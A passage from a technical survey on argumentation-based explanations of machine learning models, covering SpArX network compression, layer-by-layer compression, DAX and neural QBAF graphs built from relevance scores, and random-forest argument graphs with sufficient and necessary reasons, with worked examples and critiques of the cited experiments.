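
where |D| is the number of neurons in D. The formula takes an average over the neurons that receive and a sum over the neurons that send. A cluster-neuron should behave like a typical member, so its incoming weights are averages. But it also has to do the work of all its members in the next layer, so its outgoing weights are sums.

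Ayoobi and colleagues illustrate this with a network for XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has four hidden neurons, with these outputs:

| Input (x₀, x₁) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 3 are active on the same input and are 0.1 apart. Neurons 2 and 4 are 0.8 apart. Every other pair is more than 2 apart, so K-means with two groups merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4.

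In the resulting graph, x₁ supports the first cluster-neuron and x₀ attacks it, while x₀ supports the second and x₁ attacks it. Both cluster-neurons support the output. The graph therefore shows the rule that the output is high when either x₀ or x₁ is 1, but not both. A list with one overall score per input would not show this rule. Changing x₀ from 0 to 1 raises the output when x₁ is 0 and lowers it when x₁ is 1, so its average effect is zero.

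This graph is a global explanation, because it uses the same weights for every input. For a local explanation, Ayoobi and colleagues generate random inputs near the one they want to explain. Each of these inputs counts in proportion to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ controls how quickly its influence falls with distance. They take this procedure from LIME. The groups and biases stay the same, but the edge weights depend on how active each merged neuron is around the original input.

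Suppose neurons 2 and 4 in the XOR network have weights of 0.4 and 0.6 to the output. On the input (1, 0), they send a total of 0.4 × 2.3 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.82. The global cluster-neuron has an output of 1.9, the average of 2.3 and 1.5, and a weight of 1, so it sends 1.90. If the local version used only this input, it would change the weight to 1.82 / 1.9, or about 0.96, and the cluster-neuron would send exactly 1.82. If it used several neighbouring inputs, the weight would be a compromise among them.

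The local graph is more accurate near the chosen input, but its weights depend on that input as well as on the network. Two applicants would get graphs with the same hidden arguments but different edge weights. If the merged neurons have outgoing weights of opposite signs, an edge could be a support in one applicant's graph and an attack in the other's.

Ayoobi and colleagues also extend Potyka's translation to other activation functions. For a function φ that always increases, they replace the logarithm with the inverse of φ:

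s(a) = φ( φ⁻¹(β(a)) + α(a) )

Strengths can then fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With the hyperbolic tangent, they run from −1 to 1, and negative strengths make the terms "attack" and "support" harder to apply. For example, an attacker with strength −0.5 and weight −1 adds 0.5 to its target's total, so it supports the target instead of weakening it.

The most popular activation function, ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. It has no inverse, because it turns every negative number into 0. Ayoobi and colleagues define a substitute inverse that leaves positive numbers unchanged and gives 0 for everything else. With this definition, the translation isn't exact for negative biases, although they state that it is. For example, a neuron with a bias of −1 and a weighted sum of 3 outputs 2. Its argument has a base score of 0, since ReLU turns −1 into 0. The substitute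 inverse of 0 is also 0, so the argument's strength is 3 instead of 2. Storing the bias itself in the graph would solve the problem. The experiments compare the original network with the compressed one directly, so the error doesn't affect their results.

The networks in the experiments end with softmax, a function that turns the output scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising the score of one class lowers the probabilities of the others. The translation handles neurons one at a time and puts no attacks between the outputs, so the graph doesn't show this competition between classes, whereas Albini and colleagues' second translation of PageRank does show the competition between links.

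### Measuring what compression loses

Ayoobi and colleagues measure the mismatch between the two networks in two ways. Both are measures of error, so a lower number is better. Let O(v) be the output of neuron v in the original network on an input x, and let O′ be the corresponding output in the compressed network. Global input-output unfaithfulness compares only the final outputs:

Σ over inputs x, Σ over output neurons v, of ( O(v) − O′(v) )²

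Global structural unfaithfulness compares every hidden and output neuron with the cluster-neuron C that replaced it:

Σ over inputs x, Σ over cluster-neurons C, Σ over neurons v in C, of ( O(v) − O′(C) )²

Each output neuron counts as a cluster of one. The local versions of both formulas multiply the error on each input by exp(−D²/σ²), so errors on inputs close to the chosen one count for more. All four measures are sums, so they grow with the number of inputs, and the structural ones also grow with the number of neurons. Comparing values from different datasets therefore makes little sense.

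The XOR network shows how the two measures can differ. With ReLU, the first cluster-neuron outputs 1.75 on the input (0, 1), where its two members output 1.7 and 1.8. The squared errors add up to 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. On (1, 0), the second cluster-neuron outputs 1.9 in place of 2.3 and 1.5, which adds 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. On the other two inputs, all the hidden neurons and cluster-neurons output 0. The hidden layer therefore contributes 0.325 to the structural error.

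The error in the final output depends on the outgoing weights. If neurons 2 and 4 have the same weight to the output, their errors cancel, because one is 0.4 too low and the other 0.4 too high. If the same is true of neurons 1 and 3, the compressed network has no input-output error, although its structural error is still 0.325. The structural measure is stricter because it includes errors in the hidden layers as well as the output error.

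This measure improves on agreement between outputs because it also tests the graph's internal parts. But it only compares the activity of neurons, and an argument graph also has edges that show which arguments support or attack others. Suppose two neurons have identical outputs on every input in the dataset, and one supports approval with weight 3 while the other attacks it with weight −2. SpArX merges them into one argument that supports approval with weight 1. Both errors are zero, even though the merged graph shows one weak reason for approval in place of a strong reason for it and a fairly strong reason against it. There is some evidence that compression distorts edges more than arguments. In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues found that compression generally preserved importance scores for arguments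 but not for edges.

Similar outputs on a dataset also don't show that two neurons respond to the same thing. In the bank's records, people with low incomes might nearly all live in a few postcodes. A neuron that responds to income and another that responds to postcode would then have similar outputs, and SpArX could merge them. The cluster-neuron would take half its incoming weight from each. The graph would then be a poor description of the case of an applicant with a low income and an expensive postcode, because the two original neurons would have different outputs for her.

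For readability, Ayoobi and colleagues define cognitive complexity as the product of the numbers of cluster-neurons in the hidden layers:

Ω = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_d

For two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, Ω is 50 × 50 = 2,500, and at a compression ratio of 0.8 it falls to 10 × 10 = 100. The paper describes Ω as using the number of cluster-neurons, but there are only 20 of those. Ω is the number of different routes through the hidden layers, which may be closer than a neuron count to what a reader has to follow. However, it leaves out the inputs and outputs, and with 30 inputs and two outputs the compressed graph still has 420 edges.

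Using fewer clusters makes the graph easier to read but groups less similar neurons together, so the error tends to rise. How much error is acceptable depends on who is reading the graph and why.

### Comparisons with pruning and with LIME

The main experiments used three datasets. Iris contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The breast cancer data describe 569 tissue samples with 30 features each, and the task is to tell benign samples from malignant ones. COMPAS contains about 11,000 records of criminal defendants, with 52 categorical features, and the task is to predict whether a person reoffends within two years. For each dataset, Ayoobi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons.

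They first compared SpArX with Hessian Aware Pruning (HAP), a compression method that removes the parts of a network to which its performance is least sensitive. On the cancer data, the global errors were as follows:

| Compression ratio | Input-output error, SpArX | Input-output error, HAP | Structural error, SpArX | Structural error, HAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 9.54 |
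| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 61.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 61.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 2.34 | 116.20 |

SpArX did better than HAP at every compression ratio, and at 0.8 its structural error was about a fiftieth of HAP's. Its errors rose steadily with compression. Between ratios of 0.2 and 0.8, its input-output error grew about tenfold and its structural error nearly tripled. On the other two datasets, its input-output error rounded to 0.00 at every ratio, and its structural error never exceeded 0.05.

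The gap between the methods is large, but HAP is a weak baseline for this comparison. It is designed to produce a small network that performs well, which doesn't require the remaining neurons to keep their original outputs. Compression methods also usually retrain the network afterwards. Ayoobi and colleagues did not, because a retrained network would no longer be the one they wanted to explain. That is the right choice for an explanation, and they say that SpArX is not a better compression method in general. The comparison does show that ordinary pruning methods are unsuitable for explaining a network. Comparing SpArX with other ways of merging neurons, such as grouping them by their weights or at random, would have been more informative, because it would have shown how much grouping them by their outputs helps.

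The second comparison was with LIME, which explains one output at a time. LIME also generates neighbours of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the outputs. Here that was a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. On the cancer data, LIME's average local input-output error was 0.1623. SpArX's was 0.0055 at a compression ratio of 0.6 and 0.0156 at 0.8, about a tenth of LIME's. The difference was smaller on COMPAS, where LIME's error was 0.0224 and SpArX's was 0.0083 at a ratio of 0.8.

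Ayoobi and colleagues then tested larger networks on the forest covertype dataset, which has 581,012 records, each with 54 features and one of seven forest types to predict. They trained 15 networks with one to five hidden layers of 100, 200 or 500 neurons each. LIME's error ranged from about 0.24 to 0.37, while SpArX's was at most 0.0064 at a compression ratio of 0.8. They conclude that SpArX scales to networks of different sizes.

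These comparisons are between very different kinds of explanation. For the cancer data, LIME explains an output with 30 weights and a constant. SpArX's compressed network has 420 edges, is nonlinear, and starts out as a copy of the model it has to match. Without compression, SpArX would have zero error but explain nothing. A network made from the original's own parts would be expected to imitate it better than a linear model fitted to its outputs.

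The mismatch in size is much greater on the forest data. With five hidden layers of 500 neurons, a compression ratio of 0.8 leaves 100 cluster-neurons per layer and about 46,000 edges. The results show that the compressed network stays accurate as networks grow, but nobody could read a graph of that size as an explanation.

A fairer test would compare explanations of the same size. Keeping one cluster-neuron in each hidden layer of the cancer network would leave 33 edges, roughly as many numbers as LIME uses, so the two methods' errors could be compared at that size. Vilone and Longo's comparison with decision trees needed the same control. SpArX could also be compared with a small network trained from scratch to imitate the large one. If that network matched the outputs equally well, SpArX's advantage would have to be its structural faithfulness, which is the more interesting claim anyway.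 LIME can't be measured on structural faithfulness because its linear model has no hidden neurons.

The two methods also need different kinds of access. SpArX requires the network's weights, whereas LIME is model-agnostic.

### Compressing one layer at a time

SpArX groups the neurons in each layer by their outputs in the original network. But once it merges neurons in the first hidden layer, the second layer receives slightly different inputs, so its neurons' outputs no longer quite match the ones SpArX used to group them. In a deep network, these differences can build up.

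In the preprint *ILLC* (iterative layer-by-layer compression), Kim and Lee (2025) try to prevent this. They merge neurons in the first hidden layer, run the data through the merged layer, and use the new values to group the neurons of the second layer. They repeat this for each later layer, using the same formulas for biases and weights as SpArX.

Kim and Lee tested their method only on the breast cancer data, with networks of 5, 10 or 20 hidden layers and 100, 200 or 500 neurons per layer, at a compression ratio of 0.8. For the network with 20 layers of 100 neurons, the global input-output error fell from 0.0131 with SpArX's method to 0.0104 with theirs. They call this a 26% improvement, but they divided the difference by the new value. Relative to the original error, the reduction is about 21%. They make the same mistake with a local error that fell from 0.0079 to 0.0044, reporting an improvement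 of approximately 79% when the correct figure is about 44%.

With Kim and Lee's method, the global structural error fell for all nine networks, by between 0.2% and about 9%. The global input-output error fell for six networks and stayed the same to four decimal places for three, although Kim and Lee write that both errors improved for all nine. The best result was a drop in input-output error from 0.0337 to 0.0137, for the network with 10 layers of 100 neurons. In the local tests, the structural error rose slightly for two networks. Kim and Lee report single figures without any measure of spread, which makes the smallest differences hard to interpret, since K-means results can depend on the random starting point.

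The gains may be modest because the procedure corrects so little. Kim and Lee write that it recalculates the weights and biases to stop errors from accumulating, but their algorithm still averages and adds the original weights, so the recalculated values only affect which neurons are grouped together. They also found that an error in one layer could grow in the next, with two sharp peaks in the error across the 20-layer network. The problem was worse in layers with many "dead" neurons, whose output ReLU holds at or near zero.

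It is unclear how much this compression would help a reader. A network with 20 hidden layers is an odd choice for 569 samples with 30 features, given that Ayoobi and colleagues used two layers. After compression, each layer of the 100-neuron version still has 20 cluster-neurons, so the cognitive complexity is 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. Kim and Lee left out the argument graphs, saying that they have the same form as in SpArX.

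### Reading the compressed graph

Cluster-neurons, like ordinary neurons, have no names, so Ayoobi and colleagues label them with word clouds. For each cluster-neuron in the first hidden layer, the word cloud shows the features with the largest incoming weights, regardless of sign, with the most influential in the largest type. Features that support the cluster-neuron are green and those that attack it are red. Local explanations rank features by weight times activation instead. The bank's applicant might see a hidden argument, labelled with a large green "debts" and a smaller red "income", that attacks "grant the loan".

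Word clouds are easier to read than a label like "cluster 2", and for XOR they contain everything in the graph. In general they contain less, because a word cloud shows only the strongest incoming edges. The reader has to guess what the features have in common, and there may be no good answer. Ranking features by weight alone can also mislead if they use different scales, because a small weight on a salary in euros may matter more than a large one on a yes-or-no question.

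Deeper layers are harder to explain with clouds because the clouds become nested. A cluster-neuron in the second hidden layer gets a cloud made of first-layer clouds, and one in the third gets a cloud made of second-layer clouds. Ayoobi and colleagues suggest labeling the output directly with the input features as an alternative, but this removes the hidden layers from the explanation and brings back the flat list of features that they criticize in LIME.

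Their longest example is a network trained on COMPAS with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. They acknowledge that the graph is too crowded to read at a compression ratio of 0.2. At 0.85, three cluster-neurons remain. One attacks the prediction that the person will reoffend, and the other two support it. Two features, ten or more prior offences and "is_recid_Yes", attack the attacking cluster-neuron and support one of the supporting ones, so both connections strengthen the prediction. The remaining cluster-neuron has a single supporter, "is_violent_recid_Yes".

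Ayoobi and colleagues then check these readings against the data and present the results as a sign that the explanation makes sense. More than 99% of people with both of the first two features reoffended within two years, as did 100% of those with the third. But the network's task is to predict whether a person will reoffend, and "is_recid" records, as its name suggests, whether the person reoffended. The features are so close to the outcome being predicted that almost any method would pick them out, including a table of correlations computed without the network.

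The check also tests the wrong thing, because it shows that the features are associated with reoffending in the data, while the explanation is supposed to describe how the network uses them. Only rerunning the network with "is_recid" changed would test that. The example also shows little advantage over a list of features. The graph was more informative than a list for XOR because each input pushed the output in opposite directions by different routes. Here both routes push the output the same way, so the reader would learn as much from a high score for "is_recid" in a list.

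The picture also differs from the compressed network, because Ayoobi and colleagues left out edges with low weights to make it legible. The error measures apply to the network with all its edges. The picture therefore shows a third version of the model, after the original and the compressed one, and nobody has measured how faithful that version is.

They report "classification results" of 98.32% at a ratio of 0.2 and 94.60% at 0.85, and describe each as the same as the original. The figures differ, so they can't both be the original network's accuracy. They may be the share of people for whom the compressed network gives the same answer as the original. If so, the readable graph, at 0.85, differs from the original network for about one person in 19, and a defendant would need to know whether she was one of them before relying on it.

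For the local example, Ayoobi and colleagues choose a woman who, according to the original network and both compressed ones, won't reoffend. The graph has one hidden attacker and one weaker hidden supporter. The attacker's word cloud includes her sex, her single prior offence, her short time in custody, her crime (theft) and the absence of recidivism. Ayoobi and colleagues propose to reveal such a graph piece by piece as the user asks questions, starting with the output and moving back to the features. They leave the question of whether people can follow it to future studies.

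The example does suggest a use for such explanations. An engineer who found "is_recid" in the graph would have good reason to remove it and retrain the network, since a court wouldn't have that information when it needed the prediction.

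## Explaining single predictions layer by layer

SpArX shows a whole network in reduced form. Explaining one particular answer may require much less, perhaps a few hidden units and the inputs that drove them. *DAX* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) constructs graphs for this purpose. A DAX, or deep argumentative explanation, explains a single output through at least one intermediate layer.

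Flat lists of scores, like those from LIME and SHAP, leave out everything between input and output. Albini and colleagues point out that a neural network and a Bayesian network classifier could therefore get the same list of important features, although they work in very different ways.

### Building the graph

The first step in constructing an explanation is to choose layers and units. A unit can be a single neuron or a group of neurons. The layers need not be adjacent, so an explanation of a deep network can skip most of its layers.

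An existing attribution method then calculates how much each unit contributed to the units above it on this input. Positive contributions become supports and negative ones become attacks. The arguments have strengths but no base scores, so the resulting framework isn't quite a QBAF. The framework has to be a tree with the output at the root, so an input that feeds two hidden neurons appears as two arguments, one under each neuron.

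As in the method Rago describes, the strengths are numbers already present in the network. Albini and colleagues decide beforehand which properties the strengths should have, then look for quantities in the network that have them. One such property, additive monotonicity, requires an argument's strength to equal the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers.

For text they use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. Each neuron divides its share, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If z(i, j) is the output of neuron i times the weight of its connection to neuron j, and R(j) is the relevance of j, then, leaving biases aside, i receives

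R(i ← j) = z(i, j) / (sum of z(l, j) over all neurons l that feed j) × R(j)

Suppose the bank's network has two hidden neurons, A and B. A contributes 3 to the score for "grant the loan" and B contributes −1, so the score is 2. A's output is 2, made up of 2.4 from income and −0.4 from debts. B's output is 1, made up of 1.3 from debts and −0.3 from income. A's contribution is 1.5 times its output, so the strengths of the arguments below A are multiplied by 1.5. B's contribution is the same size as its output, so the strengths below B stay the same.

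| Argument | Target | Relation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | grant the loan | support | 3 |
| Neuron B | grant the loan | attack | 1 |
| Income | neuron A | support | 3.6 |
| Debts | neuron A | attack | 0.6 |
| Debts | neuron B | support | 1.3 |
| Income | neuron B | attack | 0.3 |

Subtracting attackers from supporters gives the correct total in each case: 3.6 − 0.6 = 3 for A, 1.3 − 0.3 = 1 for B, and 3 − 1 = 2 for the loan. A flat list would give income 3.9 and debts −1.9, which also adds up to 2. The graph also shows that the debts counted against the applicant mainly by activating B.

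The last step is to choose how to show the arguments to people, for example with a label or a picture for each hidden neuron. Most users will want to see only the strongest part of the graph.

### A news article and a guitar

In one of the paper's examples, a convolutional network assigned a news article to the category Business with a probability of 64.97%. The network slides 20 small pattern detectors, called filters, along the text. Each filter covers two, three or four words at a time. For each filter, a step called max pooling keeps only the strongest response in the article, so the filter's value depends on a single short phrase. The final layer combines the 20 values into probabilities for four news categories.

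Albini and colleagues make the words the input level of the graph, the filters the middle level and Business the root. The full graph for this article has 73 arguments. Each filter appears as a word cloud of the phrases in the training data that activate it most. The user sees the article at the top, the word clouds, and green or red arrows from the clouds to Business. The size of each cloud shows the filter's strength. Clicking on a cloud enlarges it and highlights the words in the article that support or attack that filter. The user can then trace a path from a word to the kind of phrase the filter responds to, and from there to the category.

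They also explain VGG16, a much deeper network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. It classified one picture as an electric guitar with a probability of 80.23%. The graph for this picture has 1,472,224 arguments, because every pixel can appear under many filters. The user sees 8 of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, each represented by an artificial image that activates it as strongly as possible. One filter seems to respond to guitar strings, and selecting it shows a heatmap of the pixels that support it.

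For images, the strengths come from Grad-CAM, an attribution method that looks for features with a positive influence on the predicted class. The graph therefore has only supports and doesn't show what counted against "electric guitar". At the pixel level, Albini and colleagues make a heatmap for each filter by enlarging its 14 by 14 grid of responses to the size of the picture. The heatmap shows where the filter was active but doesn't trace the pixels' influence through the earlier convolutional layers.

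### Cost, stability and deep fidelity

Preparing the pictures of VGG16's filters took up to 2.35 hours, but this is needed only once per network. After that, one explanation took 4.35 seconds for VGG16 and less than a millisecond for a small network trained on COMPAS. The time grows in proportion to the number of units in the graph. The explanations are also stable: the same input to the same network always produces the same graph. LIME doesn't guarantee this because it relies on random samples.

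Albini and colleagues also want deep fidelity, that is, faithfulness to what happens in the hidden layers as well as to the inputs and outputs. One of their tests checks whether the hidden arguments carry any information of their own. They made pairs of similar inputs by translating texts into French and back, adding noise to images, and changing one feature of each COMPAS record. They counted outputs as similar if the predicted probability changed by less than 5%. For each pair they compared the hidden arguments' strengths, σ and σ′:

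2 × Σ|σ′ − σ| / (Σσ′ + Σσ)

The median difference ranged from 24.7% to 31.2% across datasets. They conclude that depth matters, because the hidden arguments changed considerably while the inputs and outputs hardly did.

That is a fair point against flat explanations, because the test shows that the middle layer contains something to explain, but it is little evidence of fidelity. The measure can reach 200%, and strengths drawn at random between 0 and 1 would differ by about 67%. A method that made up its hidden strengths would therefore do better on this test than one that read them correctly from the network.

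### What readers made of the word clouds

Albini and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and tested them on the news classifier. Fewer than 12% said they had any expertise in machine learning. Participants did five tasks, and the chance levels below are calculated from the number of options. "Strongly" means in the top 20% of strengths.

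| Task | Success | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Match a filter's word cloud to a category it strongly supports | over 97% | at least 25% |
| Pick the phrase that activated a filter from four phrases, given its word cloud | 65.5% | 25% |
| Predict the category from the strongest supporting and attacking clouds, without the article | over 80% | 25% |
| Match a phrase to a category it strongly supports, without the cloud | over 96% | at least 25% |
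| Pick the filter's strongest supporter over its strongest attacker, given the phrase and the cloud | 85% | 50% |

The third result is the most impressive, since people could usually tell from two word clouds what the network would answer. The second is the weakest, because people could tell which topic a filter favoured, but about a third of the time they couldn't tell which phrase had activated it, which is the information a flat explanation leaves out.

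The last two tasks measure whether the graph agrees with human judgement, not whether it agrees with the network. If a filter had learned to recognise sports stories by the name of a news agency, a correct graph would show the agency's name supporting Sport. Participants would probably have picked something else, so the graph would score lower despite being correct.

The experiments used only articles that the network classified with a probability above 95%. Albini and colleagues set this limit because, if an explanation of a less confident prediction looked odd, it would be unclear whether the model or the explanation was at fault. But the limit would have excluded their own Business example, which had a probability of 65%, and people most need explanations of doubtful predictions.

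Participants also rated DAX's explanations against those from LIME and SHAP. They thought DAX gave more insight into the network's internal workings than either (p < 0.004 and p < 0.006). They trusted it more than SHAP (p < 0.002), but the difference from LIME was not significant (p = 0.32). These ratings reflect impressions, since participants could not check what went on inside the network. DAX was also interactive, while LIME and SHAP appeared in their libraries' standard formats, so the ratings may partly reflect the display.

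### Different graphs from the same relevance scores

*Argflow* (Dejl, Mangal and colleagues) turned the DAX method into a software toolkit. *Neural QBAFs* (Sukpanichnant, Rago and colleagues, 2022) adapted code from Argflow to build a variant of the QBAF directly from LRP. In this variant, arguments that represent the same neuron form a group, and each edge runs from a single argument to a group in the next layer. Every base score is zero, and a group's strength is the sum of its members' relevance.

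Relevance keeps its sign in the neural QBAF, so the edges have a different meaning than in DAX. In the loan example, neuron B has a strength of −1, and the debts that activated it have a strength of −1.3. The debts therefore count as an attack on B, whereas in DAX they support it. An edge in the neural QBAF shows the effect on the final output, so the attack does not mean that debts reduce B's activation.

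Sukpanichnant and colleagues prove that their graphs have twelve properties from the argumentation literature and suggest that the graphs may therefore align with human reasoning. The proofs depend little on the network. Attackers have negative values by definition and strengths are sums, so adding an attacker always lowers the total. Another property, that a higher base score gives a higher strength, holds only because all the base scores are zero, so none is ever higher than another.

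In their experiment, they used LRP to explain VGG16's classification of three photographs, grouping the neurons in two ways. The first, as in DAX, treats each filter as one group. The second, which Olah and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018, uses matrix factorisation to find neurons that are active together, and takes account of where in the image they are active.

The network labelled a photograph of a baby "diaper". The DAX grouping showed the baby supporting that label and the diaper attacking it. With the other grouping, most of the support came from the background and the diaper, and the baby contributed less. For a barbell, DAX ranked the plates above the background, and the other method reversed the order. DAX also showed the plates both supporting and attacking "barbell". The results for a police van were similar, except that only DAX put the siren light among the main factors.

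The network, the photographs and the attribution method were the same, so the differences come from the grouping. Relevance scores of 5 and −4 combine into a weak supporter if they are in one group, but make a strong supporter and a strong attacker if they are in separate groups. The total is the same either way, so additive monotonicity can't be used to choose between the groupings. Three photographs are a small sample, but they show that a diaper can switch between supporter and attacker without any change in the model. Sukpanichnant and colleagues say more experiments are needed to find out which method is more faithful.

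### Whether the edges can be trusted

Čyras and colleagues class deep argumentative explanations (DAXs) as approximate, and Ayoobi and colleagues object that the faithfulness of explanations built on methods like LRP is "difficult to ascertain". One reason is that a DAX can't be run. SpArX's compressed network produces outputs that one can compare with the original network's, but a DAX only redescribes a prediction the network has already made. Checking a DAX's totals doesn't help either, because LRP divides up a fixed score, and even a wrong division adds up to that score.

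The graph also inherits any flaws in the attribution method. Sukpanichnant and colleagues' version of LRP splits each neuron's bias equally among its inputs. If a neuron has two inputs and a bias of 1, an input with the value 0 still receives a credit of 0.5 and can appear as a supporter, although it contributed nothing.

Even a correct division can mislead. Suppose income contributes 5 to a hidden neuron and debts contribute −4, so the neuron outputs 1. Without the income, the sum would be −4, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron's output would fall by 1, not by the 5 that the graph suggests, so an applicant can't use these strengths to predict what would happen if a fact about her changed.

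For the COMPAS network, Albini and colleagues add a relation that comes closer to this. An input is a critical support if the hidden neuron would switch off without it, as the neuron here would without income. Their formula subtracts the input's contribution from the neuron's output and checks whether the result is zero or less. But that network's hidden neurons apply the hyperbolic tangent before ReLU, so the formula mixes quantities from before and after the activation function. If the contributions add up to 1, the neuron outputs about 0.76, so an input that contributed 0.8 would count as critical even though the remaining 0.2 would keep the neuron on.

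The best reply to Ayoobi and colleagues is that the objection has much less force for the news classifier. Before softmax, its score for Business is a weighted sum of the 20 filters' values plus a bias. A filter's contribution is its value times its weight, and setting that value to zero would lower the score by exactly that amount, so an attribution method has almost nothing to approximate at this level. A filter's value is also a weighted sum, over the words of one phrase, although deleting a word might make max pooling select a different phrase. The filters are also real parts of the network, whereas SpArX's cluster-neurons are averages.

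In VGG16, by contrast, the strengths are estimates, because three fully connected layers lie between the filters in the graph and the output. One can test these estimates by switching off the guitar-string filter, running the network again, and checking whether the score for "electric guitar" falls by as much as the graph implies.

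## Random forests and Bayesian networks as argument graphs

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each using a different subset of the features. Every tree classifies the input, and the forest returns the class with the most votes. A Bayesian network classifier takes the observed values of some variables in a Bayesian network and returns the most probable value of another.

Unlike the neurons and filters of a neural network, the parts of random forests and Bayesian networks are readable, because trees consist of rules and the variables in a Bayesian network have names. How the parts combine is harder to understand. A forest may contain hundreds of trees with conflicting rules. In a Bayesian network, one observation can cancel the effect of another, and the direction of a single arrow has no fixed meaning.

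### Tree votes as supports and attacks

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, turn a forest into a graph with three layers of arguments:

- Feature arguments stand for the values, or ranges of values, that the trees distinguish. If the trees test only whether age is above 35, age has two arguments.
- Rule arguments stand for the leaves of the trees, one for each leaf.
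- Class arguments stand for the possible answers.

Arguments for different values of the same feature attack one another, since an input can have only one value for each feature. A feature argument also attacks every rule whose conditions it contradicts. Each rule supports the class it predicts and attacks the other classes. The arguments have no base scores. A rule is accepted if all its attackers are rejected, and a class is accepted if more of its supporters than its attackers are accepted.

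Suppose the bank uses a forest of three small trees:

1. The first refuses the loan if the applicant's debts are high and grants it otherwise.
2. The second grants the loan if her debts are low. If they are high, it grants the loan only if her income is steady.
3. The third refuses the loan if she has missed a payment and grants it otherwise.

The graph has six feature arguments, seven rule arguments and two class arguments. For an applicant with high debts, a steady income and a missed payment, the three true feature arguments defeat four of the rules, leaving one from each tree. Two of the remaining rules support "refuse" and attack "grant", and the third does the opposite, so "refuse" wins two to one.

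Potyka and colleagues prove that every way of accepting or rejecting all the arguments in the graph corresponds to inputs that the forest classifies in the same way, and that every input without a tied vote corresponds to such an evaluation. The edges also have a clear meaning, because a support from a rule to a class is a tree's vote. In Vilone and Longo's graphs, an attack means only that two boxes overlap.

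However, the proof assumes that the winning class has more than half the votes, whereas the paper's definition of a forest requires only that it has the most. The difference doesn't matter with two classes. With three classes and seven trees, the votes might split 3–2–2. The forest would return the class with three votes, but that class would have four attackers and three supporters, so the graph would reject it along with the other two.

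### Sufficient and necessary reasons

A forest of 100 trees with 50 leaves each has 5,000 rule arguments, too many to read. Potyka and colleagues instead use the graph to look for two kinds of reason. A set of arguments is a sufficient reason for a class if every evaluation that accepts the set also accepts the class. It is a necessary reason if every evaluation that accepts the class also accepts the set.

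The bank's forest refuses an applicant exactly when her debts are high and she either has an unsteady income or has missed a payment. High debts and a missed payment are therefore together a sufficient reason for refusal, though neither is sufficient alone. High debts are also a necessary reason, because with low debts the first two trees would vote to grant the loan. The applicant in the example learns that her steady income wasn't enough to get her the loan, but that lower debts or a clean payment record would have changed the decision.

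A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any part of it would make it insufficient. Minimal reasons contain no unnecessary conditions, unlike the rules extracted from clusters, which could include an age range that had no effect on the network's answer. They are the same as abductive explanations in logic-based work on explanation.

Reasons made of feature arguments describe how inputs relate to outputs, but not how the trees voted. A single tree that tested debts, then income, then missed payments could give the same outputs as the forest, and its sufficient and necessary reasons would then be identical. These reasons are probably what the applicant needs, but an engineer looking for a faulty tree would have to go back to the rule arguments in the full graph, which preserves the votes.

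### Why exact reasons are hard to compute

To confirm that a set of features is sufficient, one has to show that no combination of values for the other features would change the answer. With 30 other yes-or-no features, there are over a billion combinations. A good algorithm can skip many of them, but no known method is fast in every case.

Even deciding whether a forest can produce a tie is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve many famously hard problems. Potyka and colleagues show this for forests with yes-or-no features and at most four leaves per tree. They start from a logical formula with m clauses, each true if at least one of three conditions holds. For each clause, they build a tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, and they then add m trees that always vote 0. The vote is tied only if all m clauses are true at once, so a test for ties would also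 determine whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard hard problem.

Finding abductive explanations may be harder still. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that the task is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for random forests, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class most researchers believe is larger than NP. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that strict explanations are also often too long for people to take in, and suggests accepting shorter ones that hold with high probability.

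### Estimating reasons by sampling

Potyka and colleagues define such weaker reasons for forests. A set is δ-sufficient for a class if a share δ of the evaluations that accept the set also accept the class. In the bank's forest, high debts alone are 0.75-sufficient for refusal, because the forest refuses three of the four possible kinds of applicant with high debts. Low debts are 0.8-necessary for a loan, because they occur in four of the five combinations that the forest approves.

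To calculate these shares, Potyka and colleagues use a Markov network, which represents a probability distribution as a product of simpler functions. Each tree has a function that returns 1 if the chosen rule applies to the input and 0 otherwise. Another function returns 1 if the chosen class has the most votes and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 1 for combinations that the forest can produce and 0 for all others, so the network gives every possible combination the same probability. The probability of refusal given high debts is then 3/4, as before. Potyka and colleagues point out that one can build the Markov network directly from the forest, so the argument graph motivates the calculation but isn't needed for it.

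Exact probabilities would usually take too long to compute, so they estimate them. Their algorithm picks a value or range for each feature at random, runs the forest, discards ties and counts the results. The estimates approach the true shares as the number of samples grows. If the true share is p, an estimate will be within a relative error ε of it, with probability at least 1 − η, after

M ≥ 3 ln(2/η) / (p ε²)

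samples that meet the condition, such as having high debts. For a share of 0.9, an error of at most 5% and 95% confidence, M is about 4,900.

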